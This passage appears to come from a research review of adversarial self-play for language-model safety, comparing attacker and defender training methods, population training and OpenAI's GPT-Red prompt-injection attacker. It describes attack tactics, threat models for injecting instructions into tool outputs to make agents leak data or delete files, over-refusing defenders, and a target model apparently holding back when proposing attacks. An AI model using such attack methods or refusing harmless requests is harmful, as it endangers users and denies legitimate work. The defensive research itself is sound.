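*Reflections and Fragments*, the October 2026 paper on mosaic attacks, also trains separate adapters. Mickel Liu and Natasha Jaques, who co-wrote Self-RedTeam, also worked on this paper. In it, La Malfa and colleagues measured the conflict between the two roles by the cosine of the angle between their gradients, where −1 means the gradients point in exactly opposite directions and 0 means they do not interfere, to a first approximation. The mean was about −0.008 with shared weights and near zero with separate adapters.

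If the two gradients have the same length, a cosine of −0.008 means that each defender update undoes about 0.8% of the attacker's gain from its own update, and vice versa. In the case that Nie and colleagues describe, the loss is 100%. Even if the defender's gradient were ten times as long as the attacker's, the attacker would lose only about 8%.

A conflict this small is unlikely to explain why one attacker succeeds twice as often as another. Larger conflicts at particular steps could cancel out in the average, and small models may have more conflict than large ones. The measure also doesn't capture the effects of large updates. But if the self-consistency argument described the main effect of sharing weights, the average should be clearly negative. The frozen base model and the adapters' different training behaviour more plausibly explain most of ABS's advantage at 3B.

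Training with separate adapters still improved both the attacker and the defender. On harmful objectives kept out of training, the trained attacker raised the success rate against the original Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 17% to 29%, and the trained defender lowered the original attacker's rate from 17% to 7.7%. For Gemma4-26B-A4B, the trained attacker raised the rate from 63% to 74.3%, and the trained defender lowered it from 63% to 48.5%. These results compare the trained models only with the untrained ones, so they do not show that shared weights would have done worse.

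### Attackers that decline to attack

Safety training can weaken an attacker before self-play begins. Liu and colleagues found that Llama's refusal training carried over to the attacker's role, so the model sometimes refused to write an attack. The reward for staying faithful to the seed discourages this, because a refusal in place of a harmful prompt would probably count as harmless. But an attacker that often refuses produces fewer real attacks for either side to learn from.

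AdvGame started its Llama attacker from a copy without safety training. If the attacker and defender shared weights, this would also remove the defender's refusals, and self-play would have to rebuild them. When Liu and colleagues started from a version of Llama without safety training, the trained model answered 80.6% of the harmless prompts that look like attacks, compared with 93.6% for ordinary Llama after the same training.

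Refusals also depend on what a model has in its context. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, studied automated red-teaming of tool-using agents. After each failed attack, a critic explains the failure and a proposer writes the next attempt. Within each comparison, every role used the same underlying model, and only the sessions differed.

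With a critic and a proposer in separate sessions, 57.3% of attacks eventually succeeded. When the target criticised its own failed session instead, the success rate rose to 63.2%. When the target also proposed the next attack, the success rate fell to 46.2%, and the share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%. Refusals do not explain the whole drop. In one setup with GPT-5.1, the target refused only 3.6% of tasks when it proposed its own attacks, but success at direct misuse still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues say this is consistent with the model holding back without refusing, though they make no claim about its intent.

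The target's advantage as a critic came at least partly from the record of the failed attempt, and not from its weights, which the separate critic shared. When Kang and colleagues removed the target's reasoning from that record, the success rate of later attacks fell by 6 to 17 points. A Self-RedTeam attacker cannot use this reasoning because it never sees it and learns only from the score.

These experiments involved no training, but they suggest that a developer can prevent some refusals by giving the attacker its own session and instructions, as Self-RedTeam does. Even then, Llama's refusals carried over into the attacker's role. A separate adapter for the attacker would start from the same safety-trained model and inherit those refusals, but training could then remove them without changing the defender's weights.

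## Joint training compared with training one side alone

Joint training takes more work than training one side alone, because both sides have to learn at once, even if they share weights. A developer could instead train the defender on a fixed set of attacks, or train an attacker against a fixed defender. In the two-by-two example, a defender trained only against encoded text settles on defence E and remains vulnerable to role-play attacks.

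To isolate the benefit of joint training, an experiment should change only whether the attacker keeps learning. If the comparison defender is trained only on plain requests, self-play may perform better simply because it includes disguised requests, which an attacker with frozen weights could also write.

### Training in alternating rounds

Early methods automated the cycle of attacking a model and patching it, and updated both sides between rounds. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) alternates automatic red-teaming with fine-tuning the target on the best of its own replies. *SEAS* (2024) also updates a red-team model and a target model in successive rounds. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) trains the two sides in turn with reinforcement learning.

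CHASE, which Markasserithodi and colleagues published in June 2026, also works in rounds. Its 43.2% fall in average harm score came after one round, before the attacker had responded to any change in the defender, so it is evidence for patching with a learned attacker rather than joint training.

The attacker then trained against the hardened defender for two more rounds. The score was 66.1% below its original level after the first of these rounds and 76.0% below it after the second. Continuing the contest may therefore help, but each round also gave the defender more training, and no comparison run used the same amount of training on the first round's attacks.

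In the paper's main control, the defender was trained on stored attacks from PAIR instead of attacks from a learned attacker. This lowered the average score by only 28.6%. The reductions were 72 to 87% against PAIR itself, but the defender hardly improved against attacks based on persuasion. A learned attacker thus gave broader protection than stored attacks from one method, but this protection had drawbacks. After one round, the defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it answered only 44.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

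### Self-RedTeam and a defender trained alone

Liu and colleagues trained five models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and a version of Llama with its safety training removed. For each model, they compared self-play with training the defender alone, using the same 26,000 seeds. They ran both methods with and without the added fine-tuning on the model's own replies. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B in per cent. The first four columns are attack success rates.

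| | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 16.9 | 74.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| **Defender alone** | 9.4 | 51.4 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| **Self-play** | 5.4 | 27.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| **Defender alone + fine-tuning** | 12.2 | 50.5 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
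| **Self-play + fine-tuning** | 8.0 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 38.1 |
| **Self-play without hidden reasoning** | 4.7 | 30.8 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 94.8 | 37.7 |

Liu and colleagues recommend the version of self-play that includes fine-tuning. On WildGuardTest, it lowered attack success to 8.0%, compared with 12.2% for the defender trained alone with the same fine-tuning. It also did better on WildJailbreak and HarmBench, but not on DAN, where attack success was 10.6% with self-play and 10.4% for the defender trained alone.

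The other models show a similar pattern. With fine-tuning, self-play led to lower attack success than training the defender alone on both WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak for all five models, but did slightly worse on DAN for four of them. The paper reports nine measures of resistance to harmful requests for each model, and self-play did better in 27 of the 45 comparisons, worse in 16, and tied in two. On ordinary Llama, the defender trained alone did better on six of the nine measures, mostly by less than a point.

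The largest gains, in percentage points, were on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the seeds. The gain on DAN is less certain, even relative to the original model. Liu and colleagues report that attack success against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 39.0% to 22.2%, but *MAGIC* retested the released model with a different judge and found a drop only from 32.7% to 32.3%.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of joint training, because the defender trained alone seems to have seen only the original seed prompts. In self-play, the attacker rewrote half of the defender's prompts and kept learning, and the shared model trained on 50% more samples. Any of these differences could have produced the advantage.

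On Qwen2.5-14B, self-play without the hidden reasoning or the fine-tuning had lower attack success than the recommended version in all four columns, with little loss in AlpacaEval score. But that simpler version made Llama refuse nearly half of the harmless prompts that look like attacks, whereas the recommended version works on both model families.

### The headline reductions

According to its abstract, Self-RedTeam improves the safety of models already trained with RLHF "by up to 95%". The figure matches the drop in Llama's failure rate from 6.3% to 0.3% on the plain harmful requests in WildGuardTest. These requests are not disguised, so the result does not measure resistance to jailbreaks.

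Average relative gains over the nine measures were much smaller, at 33.4% for Qwen2.5-3B, 39.5% for 7B, 44.7% for 14B and 45.2% for ordinary Llama. These averages combine falls in attack success with rises in the share of safe replies. That share was already around 90% on several tests, so it could not rise much.

These figures are also measured against each model's original version, so they include gains that require no attacker. The same calculation for the defender trained alone with fine-tuning gives about 27%, 38%, 37% and 46%. By this measure, self-play added about six points at 3B, one at 7B and eight at 14B, and nothing on Llama.

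Liu and colleagues also report that self-play improved on training the defender alone by 17.3% for the 14B model. This appears to be an average of relative changes over 11 measures, including two for harmless prompts. One of the 11, the failure rate on plain harmful requests in WildGuardTest, fell from 0.3% to zero, which counts as a 100% improvement and accounts for more than half of the average. The fall from 50.5% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak is better evidence that self-play helped.

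### The cost of self-play

All five models answered fewer harmless WildJailbreak prompts after self-play with fine-tuning than after training the defender alone. The difference was at most two percentage points for the four models that already had safety training, but the stripped version of Llama answered 80.6% after self-play and 89.4% after training the defender alone. Without fine-tuning, ordinary Llama answered 85.2% after self-play and 95.2% after training the defender alone. Attacks may therefore succeed less often after self-play partly because the model is more likely to refuse anything that looks like an attack.

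On Qwen2.5-14B, the AlpacaEval win rate fell almost as far when the defender trained alone as it did in self-play. Most of the loss of general helpfulness therefore seems to come from something the two runs share, probably the hidden reasoning, rather than from the attacker.

Self-play added 44 to 47% to the training time, but when both runs included fine-tuning, the difference shrank to 15% on Qwen2.5-7B and disappeared on Llama. A developer could instead spend the same extra time training the defender on more stored attacks, so comparing the two approaches would be useful.

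Self-play can also be compared with two defences that need no attacker model. Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal activations during training instead of rewriting prompts. It lowered attack success on WildGuardTest to 6.2% for both Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, but Llama answered only 0.4% of harmless XSTest prompts. Circuit breakers train a model to disrupt its own internal representations when it starts to produce harmful text. They barely changed Qwen, but on Llama they did better than self-play with fine-tuning on two tests, DAN (5.0% against 21.3%) and HarmBench (10.5% against 13.8%), and scored higher on AlpacaEval. Self-play did better on WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak, and it was more consistent across the two model families.

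### Freezing the attacker

*MAGIC*, published in February 2026, includes the control that Self-RedTeam lacks. Its attacker and defender are separate models that take turns training, switching every 15 steps. The attacker first learns from examples of 20 rewriting strategies, with reasoning written by Gemini-2.5-Pro. The two models then train on rewrites of 30,000 seeds, half of them harmful, with the classifier Qwen3Guard as the judge.

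The full method reduced attack success against Qwen2.5-7B from 36.5% to 2.3% on WildGuardTest and from 70.1% to 19.8% on WildJailbreak. Attack success against the released Self-RedTeam model was 25.5% on WildGuardTest. The 14B model had a lower attack success rate on WildJailbreak, 7.6%, but its AlpacaEval win rate dropped from 38.1% to 31.0%.

The next table shows *MAGIC*'s results on Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent, with parts of the method removed. The run without an attacker used plain harmful requests. The frozen attacker had learned the rewriting strategies but did not adapt to the defender.

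| | WildJailbreak attack success | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | XSTest answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
| **No attacker** | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 34.5 |
| **Frozen attacker** | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| **Joint training, unprepared attacker** | 8.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 28.2 |
| **Joint training, prepared attacker** | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

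Joint training with the prepared attacker had the highest attack success of the four trained versions, but its defender was more useful than the one trained against the frozen attacker. It answered more harmless prompts and followed ordinary instructions better. This is plausible because the attacker also gains when the defender refuses a harmless request. An attacker that keeps learning can find new harmless prompts that the defender wrongly refuses, and the defender can then learn to answer them.

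A defender that refuses more readily usually blocks more attacks, so training against the frozen and learning attackers may have produced defenders that balance safety and usefulness differently, with neither better overall. Testing this would require varying the weight on refusals in both runs and comparing attack success at the same rate of over-refusal.

Chance could also explain part of the difference in attack success. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a June 2026 paper from Microsoft, repeated its joint training with three random seeds, and attack success on WildJailbreak had a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the runs in *MAGIC* varied as much, a gap of 7 points between single runs would not be surprising. The gap of 13 points on XSTest is harder to attribute to chance, since the standard deviation on that benchmark was 1.8 points.

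### The strength of the attacker

*Learning to Attack and Defend* also trains two separate models in turn, using a method called AdvGRPO. GPT-4.1 scores each output on several qualities, and each score is standardised separately so that none dominates. The attacker trains first against a fixed GPT-4.1 and then jointly with a Qwen2.5-7B defender, with training alternating between the two every 10 steps.

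Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 85.9% to 31.7% with a 7B attacker and to 21.2% with a 14B attacker. The paper concludes that a more capable attacker produces a more robust defender. However, the defender trained against the larger attacker answered fewer harmless WildJailbreak prompts (88.8% compared with 95.6%). In *MAGIC*, strengthening the attacker by preparing it had the opposite effect on the defender, with more successful attacks and fewer refusals.

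The ablation in *Learning to Attack and Defend* varied details of joint training, but both sides kept learning in every run, so the paper cannot show how much a frozen attacker would have achieved. When the attacker skipped its initial training, average attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1%. The standard deviation also rose to 16.9 points, so an attacker that starts weak may mostly make the result less predictable. Standardising the scores together raised the average to 30.4%, while switching sides after every step made little difference.

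### Training the attacker alone

If the goal is only to find attacks, a fixed defender can be enough. In the first stage of AdvGRPO, 14B attackers learned to break GPT-4.1 within five turns on 91% of HarmBench requests. They also succeeded on 82 to 89% of the same requests against three smaller models they had not trained against. Removing a model's safety training was not enough to make it a good attacker, as a version of Llama without it succeeded only 14% of the time.

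A fixed defender does, however, let the attacker keep repeating whatever works. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to sort about 250 attacks from each method into 35 known tactics. Of the attacks written by the attacker trained alone, 86.3% used a single tactic, which was to place the request in a detailed narrative. In self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. They summarise the spread by the effective number of tactics,

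$$2^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $i$. If an attacker used $n$ tactics equally often, this number would be $n$. It was 1.9 for the attacker trained alone and 4.6 in self-play.

This is a large difference, but five tactics still account for about 99% of the self-play attacks. Measured by sentence similarity, the self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those of the attacker trained alone, but only about 4% more diverse than those of the model before training. Self-play seems to have preserved variety more than it added to it.

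Joint training does not always prevent that loss of variety. Liu and colleagues credit the variety of attacks to co-evolution rather than to any particular part of their training. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, however, the attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests even though the defender was also learning. Two methods for keeping the attacker's choice of words more random did not fix this. The paper suggests that the narrow range of attacks may explain why the defender remained weak on DAN, where attacks still succeeded at least 24% of the time.

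Joint training can make an attacker more effective against other models without making it more effective against the defender it trained with. The attacker from *MAGIC* succeeded on 58.0% of requests against the original Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 37.3% for an untrained attacker, and it also did better against Llama, Mistral and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Against its own defender, it succeeded on 9.0% of requests, slightly less than the untrained attacker's 10.5%.

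### Fresh attacks

Stored test prompts cannot adapt to a defence, so Liu and colleagues also tried three methods that generate new attacks for each model. PAIR's success rate against the Qwen models fell by 39 to 51%. The success rate of AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by selection and mutation, fell by 13 to 40%.

X-Teaming plans an attack over several turns of conversation. With GPT-4o as the planner, its success rate fell after Self-RedTeam training from 88% to 62% against the 3B model, from 88% to 80% against the 7B model, and from 76% to 66% against the 14B model. The test used only 50 harmful aims, so the drop for the 7B model represents four of them. Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, which may explain why it helps less against multi-turn attacks.

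*MAGIC* repeated the multi-turn test on Qwen2.5-7B with 158 aims and ten attack plans for each. At least one plan succeeded for 94.9% of the aims against the original model, 89.9% against Self-RedTeam and 85.4% against *MAGIC*. Self-RedTeam hardly changed the success rate of individual plans, from 50.7% to 50.4%, while *MAGIC* lowered it to 43.0%. Neither paper reports how a defender trained alone performs against these attacks, so the results do not show how much of the improvement comes from joint training.

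### Shared judges and small models

Many of these results depend on classifiers that are similar or identical to the training judge. *MAGIC* uses Qwen3Guard both to train its Qwen models and to score most of the tests on them. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B's failure rate on 320 plain HarmBench requests fell from 25.0% before training to 1.9% after. A separate test on 320 plain HarmBench requests, with GPT-4o as the judge, found a similar rate before training (25.6%) but a much higher one after (13.4%).

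This could mean the defender learned to write harmful replies that Qwen3Guard misses. But Self-RedTeam, which used WildGuard in training, shows a similar gap, with a failure rate of 4.7% according to Qwen3Guard and 19.4% according to GPT-4o. The two safety classifiers may miss the same harmful replies, or GPT-4o may count some acceptable replies as harmful. Human ratings of the disputed replies would help settle this. In CHASE, the attacker's reward and the main evaluation also use the same scoring method. *Learning to Attack and Defend* keeps training and evaluation more separate, with GPT-4.1 as the training judge and each benchmark's recommended classifier for the tests.

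The defenders in these four studies have at most 14 billion parameters. Three of the studies measured attack success on WildJailbreak, where attacks succeeded against the original models 58% to 87% of the time, excluding the version of Llama without safety training. Almost any safety training can correct many failures in models this weak, which may be why training the defender alone achieves so much of the gain. A stronger model may already resist the attacks in a fixed dataset and learn little more from them. An attacker that also learns could then matter more, if it can still find attacks that succeed.

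## Training against a population of opponents

Self-RedTeam and *MAGIC* train each side only against the latest version of the other. The defender gets no reward for resisting attacks the attacker has stopped using, so it can lose that resistance without any change in its training score. The attacker may then return to the old attacks, and the two sides can cycle as in the two-by-two example. Ma and colleagues saw a related weakness in some language models, which did well against the fixed opponent they had trained with but lost immediately to others.

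In population training, the developer keeps earlier models and draws opponents from the whole collection. This keeps old attacks in the training data, and several attackers usually cover more types of attack than one does, even if each has narrowed to a few. When the developer draws an attacker at random for each dialogue, the defender trains against a mixed strategy, which a single attacker is unlikely to learn because of mode collapse.

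The double oracle method gives the developer a rule for deciding how often to draw each opponent and which new models to train.

### The double oracle method

An oracle, in this context, is any procedure that finds a best response. The method solves a large zero-sum game through a series of small ones:

1. Choose one or more starting strategies for each side and fill in the payoff table between them.
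2. Compute an equilibrium of this small table.
3. For each side, search the full game for a best response to the other side's equilibrium mix.
4. Add the best responses to the table and go back to step 2. Stop when neither best response improves on the equilibrium payoff.

Suppose the attacker in the two-by-two example can also write requests in a foreign language, and these requests succeed 20% of the time against defence R and 30% against defence E.

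| | Role-play | Encoded text | Foreign language |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defence R** | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| **Defence E** | 50% | 20% | 30% |

If the table starts with only R and role-play, the method takes three rounds.

| Round | Defences in the table | Attacks in the table | Value of the small game | Attacker's best response | Defender's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | R | Role-play | 10% | Encoded text (60%) | R (10%) |
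| **2** | R | Role-play, encoded text | 60% | Encoded text (60%) | E (20%) |
| **3** | R, E | Role-play, encoded text | 35% | No improvement (35%) | No improvement (35%) |

The value of the small game varies from round to round because the table leaves out options that would help one side. The best responses are more informative because they put limits on the value of the full game. In round 2, the defender's mix limits the attacker to at most 60% and the attacker's mix guarantees at least 20%, so the full game's value lies between those figures. In round 3, both limits are 35%, so that is the value of the full game.

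The foreign-language attack never enters the table. Against the final mix of 37.5% R and 62.5% E, it succeeds

$$0.375\times 20\%+0.625\times 30\%=26.25\%$$

of the time, which is less than the 35% the attacker already gets. The method therefore saves the work of including it, but an attack that succeeds more than a quarter of the time is still a real problem for the developer.

In round 2, the attacker's equilibrium strategy is to use only encoded text. The defender's new model is a best response to that strategy alone, so it is E, which is weak against role-play. In round 3, the defender resists role-play better only because it still has R. A developer who released only the newest model would have a worst case of 50% instead of 35%.

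### Policy-space response oracles

Nobody can search every possible language model for an exact best response. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduces policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that trains an approximate best response by reinforcement learning. PSRO keeps a payoff table with a row or column for each trained model and estimates the entries by having the models play each other. A solver then uses the table to compute a mix of models for each side, called a meta-strategy. A new model trains against opponents drawn from the other side's mix, joins the population, and plays the existing opponents to fill in the missing entries.

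The opponents stay fixed while the new model trains, so the learning problem is stable and any standard reinforcement learning method can be used. In ordinary self-play, the opponent changes during training, so a strategy that worked a few steps ago may stop working.

Lanctot and colleagues show that several older methods differ only in the mix of opponents used in training. Iterated best response always uses the newest fixed opponent, which is roughly what CHASE does. Independent reinforcement learning uses an opponent that is still learning, and is the closest match for Self-RedTeam, except that Self-RedTeam's players share weights. Fictitious play weights all earlier opponents equally, and the double oracle method weights them by an equilibrium of the payoff table.

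An equilibrium mix may give some models a weight of zero, as it did to role-play in round 2. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a model trained against such a mix can fail in situations that no equilibrium strategy reaches. They therefore give every model in a population of $K+1$ a probability of at least $\gamma/(K+1)$. With $\gamma=0.2$ and ten models, each appears in at least 2% of games. In the example, this rule would make role-play at least 10% of the attacks in round 2. E would still be the better of the two fixed defences, but a defender that reads the prompt would now be rewarded for resisting both attacks.

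### The Red-teaming Game and its solver

Ma and colleagues brought this approach to language models in 2023 with the Red-teaming Game, and later extended the experiments in a retitled version of their paper. They treat the choice of each token as a decision within a sentence, and each whole sentence as a move in a conversation. A toxicity model scores every reply. Over a conversation of $p$ rounds, the defender's payoff is

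$$U_D=\sum_{j=1}^{p}P_j,\qquad P_j=\begin{cases}-c_j & \text{if the reply is toxic,}\\ 0 & \text{if it is neutral,}\\ d_j & \text{if it is non-toxic,}\end{cases}$$

where $c_j$ and $d_j$ are positive and grow with how toxic or how harmless the reply is. The attacker's payoff is $-U_D$.

The formal game allows a team of attackers with a shared payoff to face one defender, but Ma and colleagues mainly study a single attacker per conversation. The variety comes from the population that builds up during training.

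The training method, the Gamified Red-teaming Solver (GRTS), is a version of PSRO. It starts with one attacker, fine-tuned on adversarial dialogues, and one defender. Both are StableLM models with 3 billion parameters. In each iteration, a new copy of the starting attacker trains for about 20,000 three-round conversations against the population of defenders, and a new defender then trains against the attackers in the same way. The first prompt of each conversation comes from a safety dataset, and the attacker writes the other two. GRTS then plays the new models against the existing ones and updates the payoff table and the mixes.

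The payoff has no term for helpfulness, and the defender learned to open with a stock phrase about being an AI language model and then refuse. Ma and colleagues tried to filter out refusals with a list of typical phrases, but the defender found other wordings. Refusals also make it hard to build a varied population of defenders because they are so similar.

### Measuring variety

GRTS encourages variety among attackers by including a measure of semantic diversity when it trains a best response. Methods of this kind usually maximise something like

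$$U(\pi,\sigma_D)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Div}(\pi),$$

where $\pi$ is the new attacker, $\sigma_D$ is the mix of defenders, and $\lambda$ sets how much variety is worth. In the example, the foreign-language attack falls 8.75 percentage points short of the best attacks at equilibrium, so it would enter the population only if its diversity bonus were worth more than that. Adding it would not change the value of the game, but it would give a learning defender some practice against it.

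It is hard to choose a good measure of diversity. Ma and colleagues evaluate it by comparing the short word sequences in each pair of attacks, and their pseudocode gives the average cosine similarity as the "diversity". Taken literally, a higher score means that the attacks are more alike. Even with the sign corrected, an attacker could score well by rewording the same trick. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), recent reinforcement learning methods for prompt injection still counter repetition by encouraging differences in surface text.

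Variety can also be measured through the payoff table. By this measure, two attackers that succeed equally often against each defender are duplicates, however different their prompts look. In research on PSRO, which *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) surveys, behavioural diversity means differences in what models do, and response diversity means differences in how they fare against opponents. Response diversity is harder to inflate by rewording prompts, but it misses any difference that doesn't affect results against the existing defenders.

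The attackers in GRTS came to favour different topics. OpenAI's moderation classifier labelled 26% of one attacker's prompts as violence, compared with 1.2% of another's. But five attackers can cover five topics while all using the same tactic, and a defender may need practice against different tactics more than different topics. Semantic diversity within conversations fell somewhat during training, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the constraints of the earlier dialogue.

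### What the solver achieved

Ma and colleagues report that exploitability, summed over both sides, fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 after 15 iterations. Exploitability here is measured in units of the toxicity score and is not a success rate. Average toxicity scores in their tests against other models ranged from about −15 to 8, so 0.8 is small.

Their procedure seems to calculate this figure from the payoff table, weighting the models equally and choosing best responses only from the existing population. If so, a fall to 0.8 means the best model on each side does little better than its side's average. Near-identical models would also produce a low figure. In round 1 of the example, exploitability measured within the table is zero because each side has only one option, even though the attacker could gain 50 points by switching to encoded text. The true exploitability can therefore be much higher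 than the reported figure.

They also prove that the method converges to an equilibrium, but the proof assumes that the diversity measure is concave and that errors in the best responses shrink to zero. Reinforcement learning on a language model does not guarantee the second assumption.

The tests on outside models are easier to interpret. Ma and colleagues ran the attackers from iterations 5 and 12 against larger open models that were not used in training. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, in the third round of conversation. The first of the two comparison attackers had only the initial fine-tuning, and the second had also trained against a fixed defender.

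| Target | Fine-tuning only | Fixed defender | GRTS, iteration 5 | GRTS, iteration 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenChat-3.5 7B** | 28 | 19 | 34 | 56 |
| **Zephyr 7B** | 31 | 24 | 23 | 56 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 16 | 10 | 9 | 28 |
| **Mixtral 8x7B** | 9 | 5 | 10 | 21 |
| **Nous-Hermes-2 Mixtral** | 21 | 26 | 29 | 53 |
| **Llama-2 7B** | 1 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| **Llama-2 13B** | 1 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| **Llama-2 70B** | 0 | 3 | 3 | 13 |

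The attacker from iteration 12 did best against all eight models. It had trained for about as many conversations as the attacker trained against the fixed defender, so its advantage probably came from its opponents and not from longer training. But producing those opponents took 22 training runs, two for each of the 11 earlier iterations. The attacker from iteration 5 was no better overall than the one trained against the fixed defender, so a small population may bring little benefit. Ma and colleagues chose the attackers from iterations 5 and 12 out of the population, and other members may have been weaker.

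The same toxicity model guided the training and scored these attacks. It rated two bland news headlines about Donald Trump as highly harmful, while Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, did not flag them. Some of the later attacker's successes could therefore be false alarms. When Ma and colleagues trained a toxicity model on 30,000 examples instead of 300,000, it overfitted. The game became less stable, and mode collapse, the loss of variety in attacks, was much worse even with a population of opponents.

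After 900 training steps, the defender's average toxicity score had fallen below zero, meaning its typical reply was non-toxic, and its scores varied less. With the total number of rounds held fixed, safety training reduced helpfulness less when the training conversations were longer. Ma and colleagues suggest that the more varied dialogue kept the model from overfitting to a narrow set of prompts and replies.

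These results are for small models from 2023, whose turns in training conversations were limited to 50 tokens. Later work on jailbreaks, such as Liu and colleagues', used larger models and gave the defender an incentive to answer harmless requests, but much of it no longer trained against a population of opponents.

### Populations against prompt injection

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) also use population training to protect agents. They argue that datasets of hand-written injections contain too few kinds of attack and leave agents vulnerable to new ones. In their method, ARLAS, an attacker learns to write injections while the agent learns to complete the user's task without obeying them.

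*AdvSim2Real* (2026) trains the agent against all earlier versions of the attacker. The experiments use BrowserGym, a set of web-browsing environments, and AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools on data that may contain injections. Wang and colleagues report that the trained agent resisted a larger share of attacks and completed a larger share of tasks than the original model. That comparison does not isolate the benefit of the population, because training against the latest attacker alone might also have improved both measures.

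ARLAS is simpler than GRTS because the developer trains and releases a single agent, without needing a payoff table or a mix of defenders. That agent practises against many attackers. If the program draws them with equal probability, though, the agent practises less against the newest attacker as the population grows. With 20 saved attackers, the newest appears in only 5% of training episodes, even if the agent already resists the other 19. Favouring attackers that still succeed would use the training time better, but the developer would have to test the old ones regularly.

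*AdvSim2Real* describes *CoER* as keeping populations of both attackers and defenders, while OpenAI trains the GPT-Red attacker against a population of defenders.

A low success rate for saved attackers is weak evidence that the finished agent will resist an attacker that adapts to it. *SecPO* (2026) tested three adaptive attacks on Meta-SecAlign, an open model trained to ignore injections, and the strongest succeeded 94.0% of the time. The highest rate against *SecPO*'s own model, trained with a new loss and adversarial training, was 13.3%. An agent trained against a population also needs testing against new attackers trained against its final version.

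### The cost of the payoff table

With $K$ models on each side, the payoff table has $K^2$ entries, and adding one model to each side creates $2K+1$ more. A run of 15 iterations that starts with one model per side ends with 16 on each side and 256 entries. Estimating the success rate for one entry to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes up to about 2,400 conversations. Filling the table this precisely would take up to about 614,000 conversations, roughly as many as the 600,000 GRTS would use to train 30 best responses.

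Rougher estimates take less compute but make the solution less reliable. If every estimate is within 2 points of the true value, the mix that looks optimal can be up to 4 points worse than the best mix of the same models.

A team of attackers makes the table much larger, because the table needs an entry for every combination of the players' models. With three attackers and one defender, each with 16 models to choose from, there are $16^4=65{,}536$ entries. Lanctot and colleagues propose a variant that trains a fixed number of models in parallel and adjusts the mixes as results come in, without storing the table. In this variant, the models train against slightly outdated copies of each other. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to fill the table without playing games, while *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to train the best responses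 with fewer samples.

### Attacks outside the population

The double oracle method reaches an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game if its best responses are exact, but it may have to add every strategy first. This happens in rock-paper-scissors, where the only equilibrium uses all three moves. The method can also be slow when a simple equilibrium exists. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) constructs games in which an equilibrium needs only two strategies per player, but the method can take at least $2^{k-1}$ iterations, while the number of states in the game grows only in proportion to $k$. For $k=20$, that is more than 500,000 iterations. The result assumes the worst starting point and the worst choice whenever several equilibria or best responses are available, so typical games may be much easier, but 15 iterations still do not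 guarantee a result close to equilibrium.

With language models, the search for a best response can also fail. Suppose a new defence, F, lowers the success rate of both role-play and encoded text to 10% but raises that of foreign-language attacks to 90%. The population contains no foreign-language attacks, so F looks better than any mix of R and E, and the method adds it to the defenders. An exact oracle would immediately find the foreign-language attack and add it. A learned attacker might miss it, especially if its starting model writes only in English. Neither side would then seem able to improve, so the method would stop and report a value of 10%, even though foreign-language attacks would succeed against F 90% of the time.

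## GPT-Red and the training of OpenAI's production models

An attacker is less likely to overlook a class of attacks if it starts from a more capable model, can try out attacks on the defender, and trains for longer. OpenAI combined all three in GPT-Red, an attacker model it described in July 2026 and used in training GPT-5.6, its flagship model at the time.

GPT-Red mostly writes prompt injections. A direct injection is a message in the conversation, usually from the user, meant to override higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's. An indirect injection is placed in material that an agent reads while it works, such as a web page or an email from a stranger.

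### What the attacker can see and change

The threat model for indirect injections (the assumptions about what an attacker knows and controls) is narrow. GPT-Red can change one tool response, such as a single search result, or a few ordinary files. It cannot change privileged files, such as a user's standing instructions for a coding agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original version of what it will change. Depending on the task, its goal may be to make the agent leak simulated private data, run untrusted code or delete a directory.

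GPT-Red can also query the defender a limited number of times, but it has no access to the defender's weights. It sometimes sees everything the defender did after reading the attack, and it often sees the probability the defender gave to each token. Few attackers outside OpenAI would have that much information. But outside attackers might be able to plant text in several web pages or emails at once, which GPT-Red's rules do not allow.

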